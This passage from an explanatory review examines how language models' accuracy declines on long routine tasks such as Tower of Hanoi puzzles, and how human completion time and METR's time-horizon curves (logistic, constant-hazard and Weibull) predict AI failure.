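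The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on puzzles it could not solve, even though each answer was short. This is evidence against the idea that models fail or reduce their effort only because they expect to write a long list of moves. However, the design shortens each answer without reducing the chances to make a mistake, because the model still had to get every move right.

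Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns making moves. They began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle that can be solved in just 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved some puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution. It also had little trouble with the puzzles for a two-person boat, including the 11-move puzzle with three pairs that the models in the Apple study had failed. That early collapse was a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

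The hardest puzzles for Gemini were those with four and especially five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is much longer, but its boat holds four people, which allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor travels with their own agent, so no one breaks the rule. With five pairs and a boat for three, this routine is impossible, and few sequences of crossings work.

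In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues addressed another possible cause in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. A person at a table can see the disks, but a model writing a list of moves has to keep track of them itself. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated board that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models could also see all their earlier moves.

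The models' accuracy collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often got stuck in loops, returning to an earlier position and repeating what they had done there. The researchers conclude that the models were following fixed patterns rather than working out what to do, and suggest that a complete solution may be easier because a model can recall it from training.

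This test provides less evidence about reasoning models, because both models that used the simulated board ran without extended reasoning. Su and colleagues tested reasoning models only on writing out the full solution. These models did better than the ordinary ones, but their accuracy also collapsed. Su and colleagues ran each test once. Their paper also repeats a version of Lawsen's mistaken token calculation, although none of their models' answers reached the token limit.

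### Newer models and more puzzles

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the comparison to nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, at increasing difficulty levels that they defined for each puzzle. On average, success fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4. GPT-5 Pro had the highest overall success rate, at about 80%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was more than 70%.

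| Puzzle | Levels that all six models solved | Best results beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 and 2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
| Water jugs | 1 to 3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Logical formulas | 1 and 2 | GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1 to 3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | None | Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1 |

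GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model overall, failed on a Tower of Hanoi level that DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek V3.2 got furthest on the Rubik's Cube but often failed early on other puzzles. How far one model gets on a puzzle, or how well it does on average, is therefore a poor guide to where another model will fail.

Utsho and colleagues intended the levels to represent similar increases in mental effort across puzzles, but based them on features such as the number of disks or clues, which do not measure human difficulty. Most people would find any scrambled Rubik's Cube harder than an easy Sudoku, yet the models did far better on the cube. One likely reason is that the prompt includes the moves that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by undoing them in reverse order. Sudoku answers had to be a string of 81 digits, so a model that lost count would have failed even if its reasoning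 was sound.

The results show that accuracy still collapsed in models released in late 2025. But they are reported by level, so they do not show whether these models can handle more than eight disks. Utsho and colleagues also interpret the abrupt decline as a sign of pattern matching instead of real reasoning. The evidence for this is weak, because small errors that accumulate over a long solution can also produce a steep decline.

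Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared 101 models in *BeyondBench*. They generated new problems for 44 tasks and left out any whose solutions would not fit within a model's token limit. Most open models did well with three to five Hanoi disks and failed completely with six or more. On seven-disk puzzles, ordinary models made their first mistake at about move 23 of 127 and reasoning models at about move 89.

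Larger problems were not always harder. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra structure may help a model find the solution. Another task was to colour the points of a map-like network so that no two neighbours had the same colour. GPT-OSS's accuracy on this task fell only moderately, from 100% to 77%, as the network grew from 12 to 40 points.

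### What code tools change

BeyondBench also tested some models with and without tools. The table shows their accuracy on the benchmark's ten hardest tasks, which include the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic puzzles.

| Model | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% |

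Running code helped every model, but they still failed on many problems. Tools also changed the ranking. Without tools, GPT-5 was 28 points more accurate than the much smaller GPT-5-nano, but with all of them the gap was only two points. A model must still recognise when to use a tool and use it properly. GPT-5 did this 94.2% of the time, while a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did so 41.2% of the time.

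These figures combine all ten tasks, so they do not show how much code helped with the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen's small test suggests that code would remove most of the difficulty, since running a correct program produces the full list of moves.

### Whether people would have foreseen the failures

Within a single type of puzzle, difficulty concordance was high, in that people would mostly have predicted correctly how accuracy changed with size. Larger Hanoi puzzles are more work for anyone, and the models did worse on them. Small Hanoi puzzles may even be close to a safe region for Claude, although 25 attempts are too few to tell.

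People would have been less likely to predict where the collapse came or how steep it was. Someone who can solve the puzzle with seven disks also knows how to solve it with eight, which takes the same method and about twice as long. Claude's success rate fell from 80% to almost zero. If its chance of error per move had stayed the same, doubling the moves would have reduced the rate only to about 64%.

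How surprising the accuracy collapse is depends on the human comparison. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus writes that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi. That seems plausible for a child with real disks, who can see the position and correct mistakes. Fewer adults could write out 255 moves with no board and no errors. The simulated board made the comparison fairer, and the models did worse with it, but these were ordinary models without extended reasoning. Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor the two re-tests from 2025 gave the puzzles to people, so nobody knows how human error rates would compare.

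Across puzzles, the number of moves would have been a bad guide to where models fail. By that measure, 11 river crossings should be far easier than 100 Hanoi moves, and ferrying 100 pairs should be harder than ferrying five. A person who had tried the puzzles might have guessed better, because River Crossing with a small boat requires some thought about who should come back, while the 100-pair version is easy once one notices the routine. Some of the failures may therefore seem less strange if difficulty means how hard people find a puzzle rather than its size. But human difficulty would not have predicted that Claude would fail with three pairs while Gemini 2.5 Pro would solve them.

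Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the puzzles resembled the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. But users are more likely to suspect a mistake in a list of 255 moves than in an answer to the car wash question, which looks too easy to need checking. They are unlikely to find a mistake in the list by reading it, although a short program can find it immediately.

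Users also need to know whether the model can run code. Someone who has seen a chatbot use a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks may reasonably expect it to solve the puzzle with eight. That expectation may be wrong if the model has to write out the moves itself, and users can't tell from the question that anything has changed.

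## Long mechanical work compared with conceptual difficulty

A task's mechanical length is the number of easy, routine steps it requires, while its conceptual difficulty is how hard it is to find the right method or next step. Adding an eighth disk to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the puzzle's mechanical length without changing its conceptual difficulty.

Adding up a thousand two-digit numbers is also long and conceptually easy. A well-known puzzle about chameleons is conceptually hard, and most people would struggle to find the proof, though it takes only a few lines. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by 3. If all the chameleons matched, two colours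 would have none left, and their difference would be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of 3, so the answer is no.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. This assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

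| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Almost 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish models at 99.9% and 99.99%, although the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

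The argument is older than reasoning models. *Faith and Fate* (2023) included a proof that, if step errors are independent, failure becomes nearly certain as problems grow. Lawsen objected that such arguments assume models cannot recognise and adapt to their own limitations. The result also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is 99.9% reliable, a text of 10,000 tokens has a 0.005% chance of containing no error. But Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens can go wrong, the chance rises to 37%.

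Under the formula, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop between seven and eight disks was much steeper than that. A constant error rate can still produce something like a collapse when researchers count disks instead of moves. With 99.9% reliability per move, a model's success rate falls from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

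Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no recall from training, so any failure was in carrying out the steps.

The researchers first ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with thinking switched off. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free after 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

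To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the text it is given. Very large models without thinking performed well with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

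Qwen3 models with thinking did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern of the preceding text. Another possible reason is that the setup deleted the traces from earlier turns, and the models worked on each new turn without referring back to their old answers. Removing old turns also helped models without thinking, so training may not fully explain the result.

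Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. The table shows how many numbers reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column is the error rate this would imply if every step were equally reliable.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
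|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although by this estimate both got more than 99.8% of steps right. A user who had tried both models only on short sums could not have seen this difference. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones can presumably complete more steps. But in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's scores also fell as the number of stages grew, though those stages are far from routine.

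*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) tested which part of a routine task fails first. Qwen3-8B, without thinking, processed 400 records in a row, and for each one it had to number the record, add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. In 20 runs, it never misnumbered a record, and its other processing stayed roughly as accurate as at the start. But its errors in recognising old codes became about six times as frequent after step 200, partly because some repeats then came from much further back.

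Serval then raised one of the model's earlier record numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, still adding one correctly at each step, so every number it wrote was wrong. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps. For users with a long routine task, restating the current position may therefore help more than repeating the instructions.

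### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, replace each letter in a string with the next one, add long numbers or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, all without tools. In all 19 combinations of model and task they analysed, accuracy stayed high for a while and then fell faster than independent errors would allow. Independent errors would have made accuracy decline smoothly from the first step. The length at which accuracy dropped ranged from 7 to 344.

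In one formula that fits these results, the error rate per step grows by a fixed percentage with every step added to the task. In the hypothetical example below, the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% with each added step.

| Steps | Success with a constant error rate | Success with a growing error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 49% |
| 200 | 82% | Almost 0% |

A user who had seen the second model succeed on 50 steps would have little warning of what happens at 200. In ordinary use, however, the drop may come at greater lengths than Hou and colleagues found, because each of their prompts contained ten problems.

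Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant rate of independent errors fits badly. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, all with thinking enabled, on eight repetitive tasks. In their explanation, tiny inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier tokens accumulate until they are large enough to cause a wrong token. This would keep accuracy near 100% on short tasks and lower it on longer ones.

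In one task, models had to write out the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a rule that determines every move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. They conclude that accumulated noise caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning. The fit makes this plausible but can't prove it, since Hou and colleagues found that four different formulas fit their own data about equally well.

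### Hard steps, wrong methods and corrections

A step that looks routine may be hard for a particular model. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy for two of the Apple puzzles and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low on every move. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but on the largest puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. A model with a 40% chance of getting one move right has at most a 40% chance of solving the whole puzzle, however reliable it is on the other moves.

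Different models had trouble with largely different moves. A person applying the same strategy would have no obvious reason to expect trouble at any of them. The models did better when they wrote out eight moves ahead before choosing the next one, which suggests that a wrong move is easier to notice once its consequences are written out.

A model can also change its method as problems get longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition did not follow Raju and Netrapalli's curve, but they did once the prompt prescribed one algorithm, so the model had probably been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Other runs fail because of an early decision. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces failures on planning tasks to short-sighted early choices from which models rarely recovered. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated vending-machine business in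 which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and seldom recovered, a kind of failure that a rate of small slips does not describe.

A model can complete a far longer task than the formula allows if something corrects its slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each request supplied the strategy and the current position and asked for one move. The system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other.

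If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Voting reduces the chance of accepting a wrong move to about one in a billion, which gives the whole solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. Voting works here because the errors were mostly accidents. It failed on the hard moves in Checker Jumping because most of the votes were wrong.

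Models seem to do little of this correcting unprompted. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models written procedures of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest to 20% on the longest. A model whose first answer was wrong almost never gave the right one later, though this leaves out mistakes it fixed before giving any answer. Some of the numbers became enormous, which made the arithmetic hard as well as long, but even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 33.6%.

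The decline was much slower than the simple formula predicts. For a model that succeeds 63% of the time on 5 steps, the formula gives a success rate of about 0.02% on 95. The average covers models and operations with very different error rates, and the most reliable ones raise the average. An average curve can therefore underestimate good models and overestimate poor ones. Panda and colleagues also found that a growing share of the failures were something other than wrong results. At 95 steps, 43% of incorrect responses contained no readable answer, and models often left out steps.

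### Longer tasks and trivial puzzles

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) varied length and concept separately. They first lengthened simple tasks while trying to keep the reasoning the same. The tasks included counting how often certain words occur in a paragraph, choosing which of four sets of true and false values makes a logical formula true, planning a trip between cities, and solving word problems about people exchanging things such as apples. Each figure below comes from 20 generated items.

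| Task | Shorter version | Longer version | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting* | 1 word, short paragraph | 6 words, longer paragraph | 100% → 95% | 95% → 35% | 100% → 30% |
| Logical formulas | 4 levels deep | 12 levels deep | 100% → 35% | 100% → 35% | 75% → 17% |
| Trip planning* | Visit 5 of 10 cities | Visit 8 of 20 cities | 100% → 75% | 90% → 5% | 34% → 0% |
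| Word problems* | 1 irrelevant person | 6 irrelevant people and 60 irrelevant sentences | 50% → 30% | 75% → 35% | 58% → 0% |

*An item counts as solved if at least one of five attempts was right.

The reasoning models, o1 and R1, usually did better than GPT-4o but also declined. Even o1's accuracy at counting words fell below 40% on much longer texts. The five attempts make most of these results look better than those a user would get from a single attempt.

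Malek and colleagues describe the longer tasks as more tedious but no more difficult. This is convincing for word counting but less so for trip planning, where adding cities creates more possible routes and more dead ends, so the traveller has to search as well as persist. A formula 12 levels deep can contain thousands of symbols, and few people would call it easy.

The researchers then made famous puzzles trivial while changing as little of the text as possible. Their version of the chameleon puzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and every chameleon ends up maroon. The collection contains 97 puzzles.

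| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

Every model did worse on the versions meant to be obvious. In 22 of its 97 answers, o1 got the new puzzle wrong by giving almost exactly the solution to the original. The models were probably responding to the familiar wording, as they did when a simple question resembled the birthday paradox.

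To test this, Malek and colleagues kept the logic of 64 trivial puzzles but changed the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans. All nine models they compared did better on the reworded puzzles, but not always by enough to explain the whole gap between the original and trivial versions. On these 64, o1 solved 77% of the originals, 50% of the trivial versions and 59% of the reworded ones. Of the nine models, o3 was the only one that did better on the trivial versions than on the originals, at 75% against 73%.

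### Tedious but not hard

When asked how hard a long routine task is, people may think of the method and call it easy, but they may be much less confident when asked how likely someone is to finish it without a mistake. In the 2024 *Nature* study, the number of carries in an addition was a good predictor of how many people participants thought would fail, so people do expect long calculations to go wrong. But the participants were judging human performance. Someone who asks a computer to count or add may expect length to make no difference, as with a spreadsheet.

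The researchers themselves call these tasks "tedious but easy", and a fair comparison would need human error rates. Sinha and colleagues say that people usually get better at a task with practice, while the models they tested without thinking got worse. The claim about people seems right for the first few dozen steps, but people also get bored and lose their place. A person or model that made one slip per thousand moves would fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly a quarter of the time, unless they noticed the slip and corrected it.

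As with the Apple puzzles, length becomes misleading when a user compares different kinds of task. Most people would consider counting words much easier than solving the chameleon puzzle. But a model may have seen the puzzle's solution many times in training, while it has to count the words afresh and without a mistake. A user who checks only what seems conceptually hard will miss any errors in the long routine work.

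Users can often see roughly how many steps a task has, so length is a useful warning sign even when the method is obvious. For calculations, a model that can run code avoids most of the problem. Code helps less when each step needs judgement, such as deciding which of 600 customer comments are complaints. A model that is 99% reliable on each comment has only a 0.2% chance of classifying them all correctly, but it would make about six errors on average. That may be good enough to estimate how many customers are unhappy, whereas one wrong move is enough to invalidate a Tower of Hanoi solution.

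## Human completion time as a predictor of AI success

Counting the steps in a real task is often impractical, but people can usually estimate how long it would take them. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. It uses these ratings to calculate time horizons, which are among the best-known figures on AI progress. The method only makes sense if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR's data are also a large test of whether human completion time predicts model errors.

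### From timed attempts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
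| Write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies | 8 hours |

The researchers first timed skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, as they attempted the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the human time is one hour. For 21 tasks without a usable attempt, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

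Failed attempts do not affect a task's human time, even though only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. A task that most people fail but a few finish quickly would therefore count as short.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with access to tools such as code execution. A program scored every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run counted as a success if it reached a threshold that represented human performance.

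For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to these results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half. The same formula gives horizons for other success rates, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks.

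OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons grew at a similar pace but were four to six times shorter.

Human time predicted success well on this set of tasks. The average success rate across all models had a correlation of about −0.91 with the logarithm of human time, or an R² of 0.83 (the text of the paper gives about 0.80). This is far stronger than the correlations in most studies of difficulty concordance, but it benefits from averaging over many models and from a range of difficulty in which the longest task takes people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Human time can therefore predict success well overall and still be of little use for predicting whether models are more likely to complete a 5-minute task or a 20-minute one.

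### What counts as a long task

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are meant to be coherent units of work that are hard to split up. A set of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task. As a result, METR's data mostly leaves out long routine jobs on which small errors accumulate, at least in their simplest form.

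Human completion times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the software's regular maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

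The times are also imprecise. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR estimated the error using tasks that had several successful attempts. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. The true length of a task listed at two hours could easily be 40 minutes.

### Horizons of 16 hours and more

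METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The new tasks changed some results considerably. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes.

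Models soon reached the upper end of this collection too. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the result shows that the model can do much longer tasks than its predecessors, but not where it begins to fail.

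In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

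A model with a long time horizon can still fail on much shorter tasks. In Barry's analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it was estimated to complete half of the tasks that take people that long. Its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, so it would be expected to fail on about a fifth of tasks of that length.

### Ord's half-life

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a person would take. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance of failure the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, success declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the model's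 half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

This is the same formula as the one for accumulating step errors, but with human minutes instead of steps. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons. If a model has an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. His curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic one, with one fewer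 quantity to estimate for each model.

Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would leave 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) This may be because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the human figures also combine people of different ability, and Ord noted that the success rate of a mixed group declines more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts, even if each person's hazard rate is constant.

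### The revised curve

Ord changed his mind in 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". In the Weibull curve, the hazard rate is constant if the parameter κ (kappa) is 1 and declines as a task goes on if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

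The table compares three curves for an invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, κ = 0.7 | Logistic curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 11% |

With the Weibull curve, the model's estimated success rate is higher on long tasks than Ord first thought and lower on short ones. Its estimated error rate on one-minute tasks is about 4% instead of 1%. This matters to anyone looking for a range of task lengths where the model can be trusted, because users are least likely to check its work on short tasks.

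The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are even further from a constant rate. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, which would put its 80% horizon at almost four hours under Ord's original formula, but the fitted 80% horizon was a little over an hour. Part of the reason is that models occasionally fail on tasks that should be very easy. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on such tasks, so a few of them flatten the whole curve.

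Barry showed how strong this effect is by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the steeper curve crossed 50% earlier. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Errors on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen a model's 50% horizon, so a long horizon may be a sign that the model is less reliable on short tasks.

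### Why the curve says little about progress through one task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Hamilton's curve cannot support the conclusion that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, so it mixes changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks. Risk could still fall within a task, for example if the early decisions are the risky ones.

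Suppose that on half of all tasks, a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and on the other half it has a 10% chance. Within any one task, each hour is as risky as the last.

| Task length | Kind A | Kind B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 37% |

Nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from kind A. This makes the risk of failure look high in the first hour and fairly low in the second, because average success falls by half in the first hour and by less than a fifth in the next. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

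Zhao proves more generally that, if tasks may differ in difficulty in any way, a Weibull curve with κ below 1 or a logistic curve with β below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within every task. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which of these is happening. The experiments on long mechanical tasks, where accuracy fell faster than independent errors would allow, therefore do not contradict METR's data.

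Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. If every task had the same 50% chance of success, it would be only 25%. A single run on two-hour tasks also succeeds 41% of the time, and Zhao shows that the two rates are equal whenever the risk of failure is constant throughout each task. If the risk rises as a task goes on, the rate for two one-hour runs matches that of a single run on tasks somewhat shorter than two hours.

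Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which compares the task length at which a single run has a 50% chance of success with the length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The second length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If the risk of failure were constant within each task, the second length would be four times shorter, so by this reasoning the risk rises as a task goes on.

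The conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task of the same kind, which METR's data cannot test. Zhao tested a similar assumption on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The long versions also came with longer lists, which seem to have caused much of the drop. A model may therefore be more likely to make a mistake at the start of a long task than at the start of a short one, even if the work there is the same.

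### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems. They let the relationship between this difficulty and human time take any shape, as long as longer tasks did not become easier.

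Overall, human completion time predicted difficulty for the AI systems well. Difficulty rose steadily with human time up to about two minutes and again from about 30 minutes, but hardly rose in between. An improvement from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much smaller than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

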